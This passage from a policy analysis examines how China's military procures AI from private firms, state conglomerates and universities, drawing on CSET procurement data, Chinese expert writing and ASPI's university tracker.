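Sichuan Tengden has gone furthest into the state conglomerates' traditional business. Its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan for the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues call it one of the first known cases of a company that is not state-owned supplying a complete military system. This breaches the conglomerates' monopoly, but it would be hard to call Tengden a civilian start-up that moved into defence. Its founder had been a deputy director of an AVIC design institute, where he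 helped design the J-10 fighter, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company.

Tengden shows how broad the label "nontraditional" can be. CSET relied on what companies report about themselves because Chinese ownership records are often opaque, and it acknowledges that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries included iFlytek executives. Disguised subsidiaries of the conglomerates, such as CETC's China Far East International Tendering, would make the nontraditional group look larger than it is. Errors in the other direction seem less likely, because a private company has little reason to falsely claim state ownership.

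### Why the equal success rates are weak evidence

CSET also compared how often each group won the contracts it bid on. Nontraditional vendors won 764 of 1,254, or 61 percent. Research institutions also won 61 percent, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues argue that these similar rates are evidence against the idea that state firms face little competition, at least within this set of contracts, but they warn that the bidding data is incomplete.

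Award notices list only the three best bids, so they can overstate how often a company wins. Suppose a small drone company bids for 20 contracts, wins four, comes second or third in three, and does worse in the other 13. The notices would show four wins from seven bids, a success rate of 57 percent, when the real rate was 20 percent. A conglomerate that bid for seven contracts, won four and came second in three would also show a rate of 57 percent, which would be correct.

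CSET also chose these organisations because they had won at least twice. When three bidders appear on a notice, only one can win, so the average success rate is one in three. The repeat winners' rate is almost twice that, largely because CSET selected them for having won, and presumably also because sole-source suppliers have no rivals. About 2,000 bidders never won anything. Many of those are probably small private firms, and if so, the success rate for private firms in general is much lower than 61 percent.

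Even accurate success rates would not show that private and state firms compete with each other. CETC's institutes may mostly bid against other conglomerates for large data systems, while drone start-ups bid against other drone start-ups. Each group could then win 60 percent of its bids without ever bidding against the other. A better test would include only contracts for which both kinds of company bid, but CSET has not published such a test.

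The better evidence of competition is that private firms won 764 contracts in a market where they would have won very few a couple of decades ago.

### What the PLA asked for

Award notices give little detail about the work itself, but requests for proposal give more. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*. They found the requests with the same mixture of keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, used the model to translate them, and read a large subset by hand, checking the Chinese text for accuracy. Their report concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly leaves robots, vehicles, chips and training for later papers.

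The requests vary widely. Units wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, translate Ukrainian documents, forecast fog at sea and spot unusual traffic on military networks. One sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of material for deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) in at least ten languages, and a separate request was for tools to detect deepfakes. A security project called for over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

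Probasco and colleagues see a pattern in the requests about the sea and space, where the PLA believes the United States has an advantage. Several ask for help recognising submarines from sonar recordings or working out the orbits and likely capabilities of satellites. The researchers also found many requests for systems that help commanders make decisions, which they connect to the leadership's doubts about its officers' judgement.

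Many of the requests also require the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing, whereas Liao and Arostegui give two or three years as the normal development time for military equipment. Probasco and colleagues think that many of the requests are for trials or prototypes, because most have small budgets and none is for a major weapon system. The slow process still applies to missiles and warships, but the PLA seems to have found a quicker way to try out software.

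This speed makes it easier for commercial companies to take part, since few start-ups can wait three years for a result. But many of the requests require the bidder to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new AI companies in a field where they matter a lot. The rule applies to the bidder, so an older firm could presumably deliver a system that runs on a much newer company's model.

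The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not show what share of its projects the PLA completes, because a single project could produce more than one request, such as an early statement of intent, a price enquiry or an open tender. Probasco and colleagues do not count requests by type, because many are too vague or cover several tasks. Their statements about what the PLA emphasises are therefore impressions from reading the documents. These impressions are useful but hard to check, especially because the documents are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite individual ones, given how sensitive they are.

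### Is the approach working?

A month after the report on requests, the same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, argued more boldly in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that "the PLA is delivering". They describe a military that tries what is already available instead of waiting for AI breakthroughs. It experiments cheaply in many areas at once and expects small improvements to add up. The PLA also benefits from the habits of rapid improvement that Chinese firms learned in robotics, batteries and manufacturing.

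Their argument holds even if most projects fail. If a unit spends $150,000 on an AI tool and finds after five months that it doesn't work, it has learned something for little money. An officer who has tried four tools will probably write a better request for the fifth. The researchers expect this trial and error to keep the gap between the Chinese and American militaries narrow, even though the United States still has more computing power, technical talent and combat experience.

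The evidence for delivery is thin, however. Their example is that the PLA "is developing" swarms of drones that can coordinate attacks, which does not show that it has fielded them. The more careful February report stated that the requests do not reveal whether proposals led to working systems that units adopted, and that the researchers had no information on technical quality. The documents they cite a month later do not fill that gap. In April, two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, drew on documents from as late as 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They conclude that the PLA is moving quickly to deploy AI, but say that public procurement documents do not allow comprehensive claims about adoption.

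*China's AI Arsenal* also gives some of the best reasons for doubt. Training military AI requires data that is not on the internet, such as classified images of weapons or the electronic signatures of radars, and the PLA lacks many of these data sets because it has fought so little. Drones also need trained operators, attack plans and ways to avoid destroying each other.

Cheap trials are valuable only if somebody uses the results. If a navy laboratory tests a sonar tool and files the report, the PLA as a whole learns almost nothing, and the next laboratory may pay for the same experiment. Follow-on orders would be good evidence that the results are being used. The 338 repeat winners don't establish this, because CSET counted contracts for each supplier, and a supplier's two contracts could come from unconnected units. For now, the records support the claim that the PLA is experimenting widely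 and quickly, but it is only a reasonable guess that these experiments are delivering results.

### Were private suppliers already there in 2020?

The military had private suppliers before 2023. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, drew on more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and 273 suppliers. Most of these suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, although many had received money, equipment, staff or information from the state.

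AI made up only about 1.9 percent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. That share is calculated from a much smaller set than the 66,000 records, of which 343 would be only half a percent. The researchers still estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

The 2021 figure is an estimate for the whole military, while the 2025 figure of $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year, adds up only the prices that units chose to publish. The gap between them does not mean that the PLA cut its AI spending by five-sixths. The two studies also defined AI purchases differently and drew on different records, so comparing them does not show whether the private share rose or fell between 2020 and 2024.

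In the older study, McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is responsible for the number of private suppliers. The burst of new vendors between 2015 and 2017 came as Xi was making fusion a national strategy, which is consistent with the policy having an effect. But those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies, and new makers of drones or image-recognition software look for government customers in most countries, with or without such a policy.

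CSET's data does not go back far enough to show how many private firms sold technology to the PLA before the reforms, so it cannot be used to test the policy's effect. The 2021 study found that private companies were already common among AI suppliers by 2020. The military purges since 2022 and the popularity of DeepSeek's models since 2025 are therefore unlikely to have brought these companies in, though both may have helped them win more work.

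### What the notices leave out

The datasets contain no classified contracts. The PLA posts public requests partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before, so public notices probably overrepresent newcomers. Conglomerates have traditionally received contracts for major weapons without competition, and a good deal of that business never appears in public. Nontraditional vendors received 26 percent of the money in the most open part of the market, and their share of all military AI spending is probably lower. Secret projects with private companies would raise that share, but outsiders don't know how many there are.

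The disclosed AI contracts are also a tiny share of China's military spending, which is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. If the true figure were $300 billion, they would be less than 0.1% of it. A sample that small can describe part of the market well and still be a poor guide to the rest.

The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026), which uses a separate database of Chinese government procurement, points out that award records identify successful bidders but do not show delivery. The database also conceals the names of some buyers, which usually means that they are sensitive state bodies. Contracts between Nvidia's listed partners in China and defence-linked buyers averaged about $250,000, close to the $256,000 average for all of CSET's priced awards, so small contracts do not seem to be peculiar to CSET's collection.

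The company named as the winner on a notice may also be a middleman. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. He found that buyers relied increasingly on intermediaries and shell companies, and that some American chips were hidden inside servers described as domestic in the paperwork. A dataset like CSET's would count a reseller as a supplier, though it may only deliver the equipment and take on the risk.

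Both of CSET's large datasets also stop in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous. In late 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on the company's models. The balance between old and new suppliers may have changed since December 2024, but no comparable count exists for 2025 or 2026.

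### Buying, commissioning and working together

The records are strong evidence that the PLA buys from commercial companies. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms, which civilians also use.

Many contracts are for developing new products. For example, PIESAT won $222,111 to develop a virtual training system for drones, and iFlytek Digital's translation system was also a development project. This takes more cooperation than buying an existing product, since the unit has to explain what it wants and the supplier has to understand it. But the arrangement can still be one-way, with the military paying, the company delivering, and the relationship ending there.

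An award notice does not record who supplied the training data, whether officers and engineers worked side by side, who may reuse the result, or whether the unit's needs changed what the company did next. Without these details, it is hard to tell joint development from a commission of this kind. Some of the requests, though, are for algorithms that recognise submarines by sound, help torpedoes home in on targets, or let missiles ignore background clutter, and a commercial firm could hardly do these jobs well without military recordings. The notices do not show whether the units are sharing such data, which would be real cooperation, the suppliers are making do with simulated and public data, or the work is going to conglomerates and defence universities that already have access to it.

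The three-to-six-month deadlines make sharing less likely in most cases. Six months is enough to adapt an existing product, but it leaves little time to clear staff for secret work, release classified data and train a model on it. Short projects could still lead to longer ones. According to McFaul and colleagues, companies compete for these small public contracts partly because success can lead to sole-source or invitation-only work, which can be more profitable and may not be public. If that happens often, companies would disappear from the public records when they began working closely with the PLA.

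Procurement records miss some of the contact between AI companies and the military. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* covers a US congressional report that describes several visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit, the latest in August 2026. The congressional report does not describe their discussions. The visitors may have been there for a sales presentation or to plan a joint project, but neither would appear in procurement records unless it led to a published contract.

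## What Chinese military and civilian experts say about the gaps

Procurement notices show what the PLA wants to buy but contain very little about how well buyers and suppliers work together. Chinese officers, engineers and academics write about this, mostly in Chinese journals meant for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 130 articles about AI and warfare published between January 2020 and December 2022, found through CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. It looks most closely at the 59 that discuss obstacles.

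People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 list no affiliation. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or another government body, so the writers are mostly insiders working under official supervision.

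Most of these experts think the United States is ahead in military AI. Two researchers at a Tsinghua laboratory say China is "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Many also share the official hope that AI will let the PLA overtake its rivals, and they describe the technology's defects as problems to fix.

### Problems any army would have

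Many of these experts' complaints are unrelated to how China's sectors cooperate. Many don't trust current AI. They worry that nobody can explain or predict what it does, that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs, and that a mistake could start a war or make one worse. They also expect soldiers to avoid systems they don't trust. Testing won't easily build trust, because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Bresnick notes that the Pentagon has similar worries.

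Some sensor problems come from geography and physics. Crowded waters make it hard to tell a warship from a civilian vessel, and underwater sensors are not as good as the experts want. Some experts doubt that exercises can make up for the PLA's lack of combat data, because exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, and a model trained on them may behave differently in a war. Better relations with Alibaba would not provide the missing data, because no Chinese company has recordings of a modern war either.

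Similar doubts appear in the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined about 370 articles on military theory that the paper published in 2023, 132 of which discuss military AI. Some writers warn that reconnaissance data arrives unlabelled and mixed with enemy deception, so methods that work well for image recognition or self-driving cars have limits in war. If they are right, the PLA would have to adapt civilian AI heavily even if every company were eager to help.

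### Complaints about coordination

Fewer of the complaints in the 59 articles are about relations between organisations, and the most useful of these concern data. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy, writing about naval gunnery, say the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, so other units cannot train their systems on it. They suggest working with commercial data-processing firms, which they think would be cheaper and produce better training material. Two other authors, writing about military communications networks, complain that the PLA keeps poor track of the data it has. Neither other units nor defence suppliers can see what exists, so a company may not know that a unit has sonar recordings it could ask for.

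Standards are partly a coordination problem too. According to Bresnick, some authors describe military systems being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and others say drone boats and underwater vehicles lack robust common standards. A company can sell one program to 20 units if they all store their data in the same way. Otherwise it has to build a slightly different version for each, which would suit a small integrator better than a large developer. The problem isn't unique to China. According to the same literature, the American military has put off expanding its drone fleets while it tries to make its existing systems work together.

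This is thin evidence that the sectors coordinate badly. Bresnick cites only one article for the paper records and one for the invisible data. But he searched for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", not for complaints about coordination, so he could easily have missed an article about contracts or university partnerships. He also left out the articles' comments on the PLA's workforce. We therefore can't infer much about how common the problem is from the small number of coordination complaints.

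Another difficulty is how candid the experts can be. Those outside the PLA may not know what it has built, those inside may not be allowed to say, and censors can remove whole publications. To allow for self-censorship, Bresnick counts an author's recommendations as evidence of a shortcoming. That is reasonable, but it will sometimes count an engineer's wish for something better as a problem.

Authors may also exaggerate. The most detailed criticism of Chinese sensors comes from the vice-chairman of a sensor industry association, who concludes that the government should fund companies that develop materials and chips for sensors. He may well be right about the quality, but he would have a reason to complain even if the sensors were good. The Dalian naval instructors are more believable, since they have little to gain from admitting that their service keeps its records on paper.

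In *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, Wang (王, 2025) surveys military-civil fusion in AI for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research. Wang agrees that ordinary private firms cannot easily access military data, let alone clean and label it, but leaves open how much this limits cooperation.

Some of the companies in the study seem to have found a way around the problem. One is Datatang, which sells training data and labelling services and is therefore the sort of partner the Dalian paper refers to. It has a seat on the council of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a national society with more than 13,000 individual members, chaired by an air force research unit. Wang thinks firms on the council learn early what the PLA needs, which helps them when they bid.

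Baiyang, an AI start-up with staff from Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, may have gone further. It has tested the main technology for a sonar system that combines AI with a large amount of underwater sound data. Its investors include a sonar manufacturer and a technology-transfer institute under SASTIND. The manufacturer could plausibly have supplied the data, though Wang does not name a source. If it did, the investment gave the start-up data that it might not have got through an ordinary contract. A council seat is weaker evidence, since it shows that a company and the military are in regular contact but does not show that they exchange data.

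### Doors that look open

Chinese business owners often describe the barriers in markets that are open on paper as doors. A "glass door" lets them see an opportunity, but an unstated rule keeps them from reaching it. A "spring door" lets them in and then pushes them out again, and a "revolving door" brings them back to where they started. People use these phrases about many industries, and the complaints about defence work are much the same.

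One of the fuller accounts is *总体国家安全能力的生产方式变革*, an article by Qi Haotian of Peking University on how China organises defence production. Qi (2019) supports military-civil fusion and wants it to go faster. The government formally encouraged private investment in the defence industry in 2012, but years later Qi still found the entry procedures too complicated, and wrote that both the industry's regulators and the PLA's equipment departments had "invisibly" raised the threshold.

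Qi gives the example of private Chinese firms that made better gun sights, periscopes and binoculars than their state-owned rivals and exported them in large numbers, but could not sell them to the PLA. Qi also cites one of the country's best makers of infrared equipment, which had been shut out of the military market because it was private. In both cases the products existed and foreign customers were buying them, so the technology was not the problem.

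Qi blames a divided legal system, in which military and civilian authorities write separate rules on standards, purchasing and intellectual property, and departments do not agree on what the key terms mean. This helps to explain why the military-civil fusion law has taken so long. By 2019, more than ten years had passed since the first proposal, and dozens of departments had worked on it.

But Qi also reports progress. An index from a Xinhua company and two partners rose from 100 to 155 in five years. One of its seven components is how hard the leadership is pushing the policy, so the index would probably have risen even if very little new technology had reached the PLA.

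Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, was more critical in *Can “China Model” Compete?* (2021). Lim built a dataset from policy documents and concluded that, despite the political and financial effort, the policy had fallen far short of its original aim of getting defence and private firms to compete and cooperate.

Later Chinese complaints are more about what happens to private firms after they enter the defence market. Liu and Zhang (2019), who teach at the Armed Police's logistics college, describe "credit discrimination" against these firms in *建立基于应收账款的民参军企业授信增信体系研究* and propose that banks lend against the money customers owe them. *对民营企业装备承制单位资格日常监督的思考* (2024), an article about supervising private suppliers, describes a shortage of military representatives. Many have left, while the number of private firms they have to supervise keeps growing as the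 market opens.

The newest of these texts, *Military-civilian Collaborative Innovation Empowering New Quality Productivity* (2025), covers military-civilian innovation as a whole. It was published in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and still lists unfinished institutional reform, incomplete policies and inadequate shared facilities. Academics who write about reform tend to find that more of it is needed, so this list alone is weak evidence. But the complaints are harder to dismiss because supporters of the policy have been making them for so long.

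Officials prefer to talk about success. Xinmin Weekly's upbeat report on private suppliers quotes Long Hongshan, a former chief engineer of SASTIND, who says these companies matter more and more in small and unmanned systems. His old agency was responsible for the reforms, so he could be expected to give a favourable account. Still, his claim fits the case of Tengden's combat drone. The mention of unmanned systems is probably the important part, because the conglomerates had decades to entrench themselves in tanks and fighter jets but much less time in small drones.

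The PLA has also made it easier for outsiders to approach it. Wang describes the "Huiyan Action", through which the Equipment Development Department invites ideas from private companies, civilian universities and research institutes, in principle every six months. It pays up to 2 million yuan for promising technology that needs more work, and up to 10 million for technology that could go into military equipment within one to three years. In May 2025, more than 500 private firms showed their products at a military technology fair in Beijing.

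### Everyone building the same thing

Other critics think China wastes effort because too many organisations do the same work. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, collects their statements from Chinese media and journals. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sees no need for every province and city to build its own AI industry, and expects overcapacity and bad debts if they try. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, has a similar worry about local governments that hand out tax breaks and investment. In July 2025, Xi asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

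These critics are talking about the civilian economy, so their remarks are not direct evidence about the PLA, but they do show that Beijing has trouble coordinating even its own local governments. Xi's question carries more weight than an academic's would because he was criticising the results of a policy he had promoted.

The complaint about duplication can be self-serving too. In 2023 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the repeated development of basic models "a tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu already had such a model and wanted other companies to build on it. DeepSeek was one of the companies that developed their own models anyway.

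Something similar happened in the arms industry. Wang lists seven defence conglomerates that each set up an AI institute between 2021 and July 2022, six of them in Beijing. Five of the institutes cover unmanned systems. Some of this overlap is sensible, since a shipbuilder and an aircraft maker need different machines, but it also suggests that the conglomerates first responded to AI by building up their own laboratories. Wang expects friction when they work with start-ups, which have flatter structures and tolerate failed experiments, while the conglomerates are large and protective of their own departments.

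Fu also found complaints about the link between companies and universities. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, said in 2021 that everyone encourages this cooperation but it often fails in practice. A professor can usually take a temporary post in industry, but universities often refuse to take people back from companies, and hiring someone from industry to teach requires several approvals. In a survey by Nanjing University researchers, nearly 58 percent of companies thought traditional university teaching did not meet their needs, and about 54 percent saw no stable channel for talking to universities. The second figure is more informative, because employers in most countries complain about graduates. The survey covers companies in general, and AI developers that recruit from Tsinghua may have a much easier time.

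### Who may act on a machine's advice

In *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, a *Foreign Affairs* article published at the end of 2024, Bresnick argued that problems within the PLA could hamper its use of AI in battle. When announcing the article, he described these as "political and organizational challenges". He is more specific in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), where he writes that centralised decision-making may stop the PLA from making good use of AI that advises commanders. He also doubts whether the PLA has enough technically skilled people.

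A program that combines radar, satellite and drone data might give an officer a recommendation in seconds instead of half an hour. But if he has to ask a superior before acting on it, most of the time saved may be lost, and a better model from a better company would not recover it.

Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, makes a related point from Chinese military writings. He argues that political commissars, who share authority equally with commanders, may slow down decisions made with AI (Washington Times, 2025). Both arguments are about the future. Neither Bresnick nor Wortzel gives an example of a Chinese unit that had a good AI system and failed to use it for this reason, though few examples would be expected in a military that has not been at war.

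Political control arguably also makes the PLA want AI more. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a 2025 study from an American research institute, raises the possibility that leaders worried about corrupt or disloyal generals will use AI in command to bypass them. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, goes further and argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust his officers' competence.

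In public, the PLA insists that commanders will stay in charge. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point grew only from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the newspaper writing more about AI in command, and only a little from greater insistence on human control.

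Lim counted phrases by keyword and did not interpret each article. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without approval, so it cannot show what officers think in private. Lim uses it as a record of the position that the PLA keeps choosing to repeat. It is good evidence for that, but not for how a brigade would behave in a crisis.

The same newspaper favors AI that helps commanders make decisions. This was the most common use in the 2023 articles that Takagi examined, with 40 articles compared with 27 on unmanned weapons. The PLA also requests proposals for many such systems. Companies can therefore sell the PLA advisory tools even if no one has decided how much authority the tools will have.

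Bresnick's doubts about command are compatible with *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), in which he and two colleagues took a more confident view of PLA experimentation. Laboratories can test many decision aids under the present rules, but using one in a war would mean deciding which officers may act on its advice without asking permission first.

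## Universities as the link between companies and the military

A Chinese university can train an AI company's engineers, share a laboratory with that company and do classified research for the navy. Universities are therefore an obvious place for civilian technology to cross into military use, especially because many already have secrecy clearances that an AI company would struggle to get. But a university that works with both sides connects them only if something from one side reaches the other, as when a professor develops a method with a company and then uses it in a sonar project.

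### How ASPI rates China's universities

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs the best-known database of universities' military ties, which it launched in November 2019 with money from the US State Department. For the accompanying report, *The China Defence Universities Tracker*, ASPI searched the websites of Chinese universities and government agencies for signs of military and security work, then rated each institution's risk as "very high", "high", "medium" or "low". It rated 92 institutions "very high", including every PLA academy and defence conglomerate in the database and 20 civilian universities. It rated another 23 civilian universities "high" and 44 "medium" or "low".

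ASPI's rating of a university depends mainly on how many defence laboratories and defence research topics it has, how closely it works with the arms industry, which agency supervises it, and whether anyone has linked it to espionage. ASPI uses the ratings to warn foreign partners that their research could end up helping the PLA, which isn't quite the same as measuring how well a university and the PLA work together. For example, it rates Shanghai University "high" partly because of its links to China's territorial claims at sea, which have little to do with AI.

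By 2019, the arms-industry regulator SASTIND and its predecessor had signed 101 agreements with other agencies to help develop 61 universities, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). At least 38 of the agreements date from 2016, the year after Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. Under the agreements, SASTIND funds defence-related subjects and laboratories and helps universities join military projects. ASPI also found more than 160 defence laboratories at civilian universities. More than 150 universities had clearance for classified weapons work by November 2017, though ASPI could identify only eight with top-secret clearance.

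The burst of agreements in 2016 is some of the better evidence that the fusion policy changed what institutions did, though it doesn't show that the research was good. SASTIND was also behind on its own plan. According to one university it supervises, the agency wanted each such university to have five to eight defence subjects and one or two defence laboratories by 2020. ASPI thought the agency was unlikely to meet that target in full.

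ASPI relaunched the database in September 2025 and has updated it often since. The current version is 3.2.0, according to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), which has release notes up to November 2026. It uses the same four ratings but does not rate the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, and it has no entries for private companies. According to *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms makers since 2019, and ASPI had changed its ratings to reflect this. The release notes give newer examples from 2026. One of the Seven Sons in Nanjing signed an agreement with an institute of the state aero-engine maker for the new Five-Year Plan period, and the president of the PLA's Army Engineering University visited two civilian-run universities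 to discuss research and training.

### What universities sell to the PLA

CSET's collection of AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 is narrower but more concrete evidence, because each notice records a payment for a particular job. McFaul and colleagues count 423 contracts that went to research institutions.

| Winner | Contracts | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 92 | Algorithms that pick out magnetic anomalies |
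| Seven Sons | 114 | A system that helps people and machines make decisions together, for about $167,000 |
| Other research institutions | 224 | Software that creates virtual targets for testing drones |
| Total that CSET reports | 423 | |

The three groups add up to 430, seven more than the total. CSET does not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter. The Academy won just over a fifth of the contracts but $19.8 million of the $43.4 million in published prices. A few large awards could explain its larger share of the money, especially since many notices give no price.

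Among universities, Northwestern Polytechnical won the most contracts, with 33. Shanghai Jiao Tong, a civilian university, won 15, more than some of the Seven Sons did. Tsinghua won seven, including the one for virtual drone targets.

CSET also checked the winners against ASPI's ratings. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 29 had a "high" or "very high" rating, 14 had a "medium" or "low" one, and eight were not in the database. Without the Seven Sons, all of which ASPI rates "very high", only half of the other 44 had one of the top two ratings. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles map their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the database, won three, including one for hardware that helps a swarm navigate.

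The PLA buys AI research from a much wider range of universities than those known for defence ties. But its ties to these other universities may involve few people. CSET counts contracts per university, and three or five contracts in two years could all belong to one professor's research group, without the rest of the university knowing about them.

Universities' work for the PLA seems closer to joint development than most of what the PLA buys from companies. Shanghai Jiao Tong won a contract to research how to control a decision-making neural network, and Beijing Jiaotong University won one to build tools for measuring how uncertain a learning system is. A unit can order a drone from a catalogue, but a professor would need to discuss either of these projects with the buyer at some length before starting. The PLA appears to be able to use universities to turn general AI methods into military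 prototypes. The contracts contain no sign that an AI company helped.

### Companies on campus

Commercial companies usually work with universities by funding laboratories and hiring graduates. ASPI found earlier that China produces a great deal of important research in critical technologies but has been weaker at turning it into products. The Strategist's article describes sweeping government changes meant to fix this, including technology-transfer centres on campus and research centres sponsored by large technology companies.

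Several new partnerships between universities and companies began in 2026. Peking University's graduate school in Shenzhen set up a laboratory for AI agents with a Beijing company, Yuankong. A former campus of the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, took a new name and signed agreements to run eight industry colleges with Alibaba, Huawei, JD.com and five other companies. ASPI lists these partnerships but does not assess what they produce. A Tsinghua dean complained in 2021 that such cooperation often fails in practice, which could still be true of many of them.

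The evidence on recruitment is stronger. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found career information for 201 of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. All but four had studied or worked at a Chinese institution, and 111 had never had an affiliation outside China. Of the 201, 53 had been affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, 21 with Peking University and 16 with Tsinghua. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, most of them for a single year.

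An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors, up to DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026. The share who had spent their whole careers in China barely changed, at 53.5 percent (145 of 271). Most of the 80 authors who had spent time at American institutions are now in China.

The exact numbers are uncertain. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, where an affiliation can mean a degree, a job or a short visit. Some of the matches also look doubtful. The 2025 data lists a few DeepSeek authors at American medical institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, and gives the average author 61 publications, a lot for a young company's staff. The catalogue may have merged people who share a name, which would probably overstate how many authors have been abroad and could also inflate the count for an organisation as large as the Academy.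 Neither error would change the main finding that Chinese universities trained most of the people behind one of China's best AI companies.

DeepSeek is only one company, and others may hire differently. Still, universities clearly supply the AI industry with people, and they do so without much help from a ministry.

### Where the graduates go

The Seven Sons supply the arms industry in a similar way. According to ASPI, more than 10,000 of their graduates join the defence research sector every year, just under 30 percent of those who find jobs. Among those with doctorates, the share is as high as half. The arms conglomerates are among the biggest employers, as are Huawei and ZTE.

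About 70 percent of employed graduates from the universities closest to the PLA went to work outside defence. At the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu, which CETC has helped to supervise since 2006, only 16.4 percent of the 2017 graduates who found jobs went into defence. These figures are from 2017 and 2018 and cover every subject, from metallurgy to management. AI graduates have had many more commercial offers since then, so the share of them going into defence may well be lower.

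The DeepSeek studies start from people who already work with a company, so they don't show how many of Tsinghua's AI graduates chose a conglomerate or a military laboratory. Neither these studies nor ASPI's data cover pay, so there is only indirect evidence on whether the PLA can compete for the best people.

One piece of that evidence is a national scholarship for students who agree to work in defence. The conglomerates and the nuclear weapons programme sponsor 2,000 students a year through it, and each student must then work for their sponsor for five years. An employer with plenty of good applicants has less need for such a contract, so the scholarship hints that defence employers have trouble recruiting. It is only a hint, because many armed forces sponsor students, including ones that recruit without much trouble. The PLA's shortage of officers with the technical skills to supervise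 its contractors also suggests this difficulty.

Freedom to publish probably matters too. DeepSeek puts its researchers' names on widely read papers. The median author in the 2025 study had 249 citations, and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's work. A researcher who trains a classified sonar model for the navy gets no comparable recognition.

A university job lets a researcher do defence work while keeping an academic career. Beihang, one of the Seven Sons, spends roughly 60 percent of its research budget on defence, yet ASPI ranks it among the world's top ten institutions for research in several critical technologies, including drones. A Chinese study that ASPI cites estimated that more than half of the academics at the Seven Sons had worked on defence projects. Many of them might never have accepted a post in a military laboratory. The PLA gets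 some of their time without having to recruit them, which may be the most valuable thing universities do for it.

### Universities in search of Nvidia chips

Universities' chip purchases give some idea of how much computing power they can get from the state. Bloomberg reviewed Chinese procurement records and laboratory websites for an article published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. It found that at least seven universities that support the armed forces or the arms industry had sought access to the H200, the most powerful AI chip that Washington has let Nvidia sell to China. Its criteria were fairly strict, counting joint research or a signed agreement with the PLA or the defence sector but not hosting a military visit or a recruitment drive.

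Many of the requests were for a single server with eight chips, which suits a research group but is far too small for training a frontier model. The cybersecurity schools at two of the seven universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, wanted to rent H200s. Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the seven got what they asked for.

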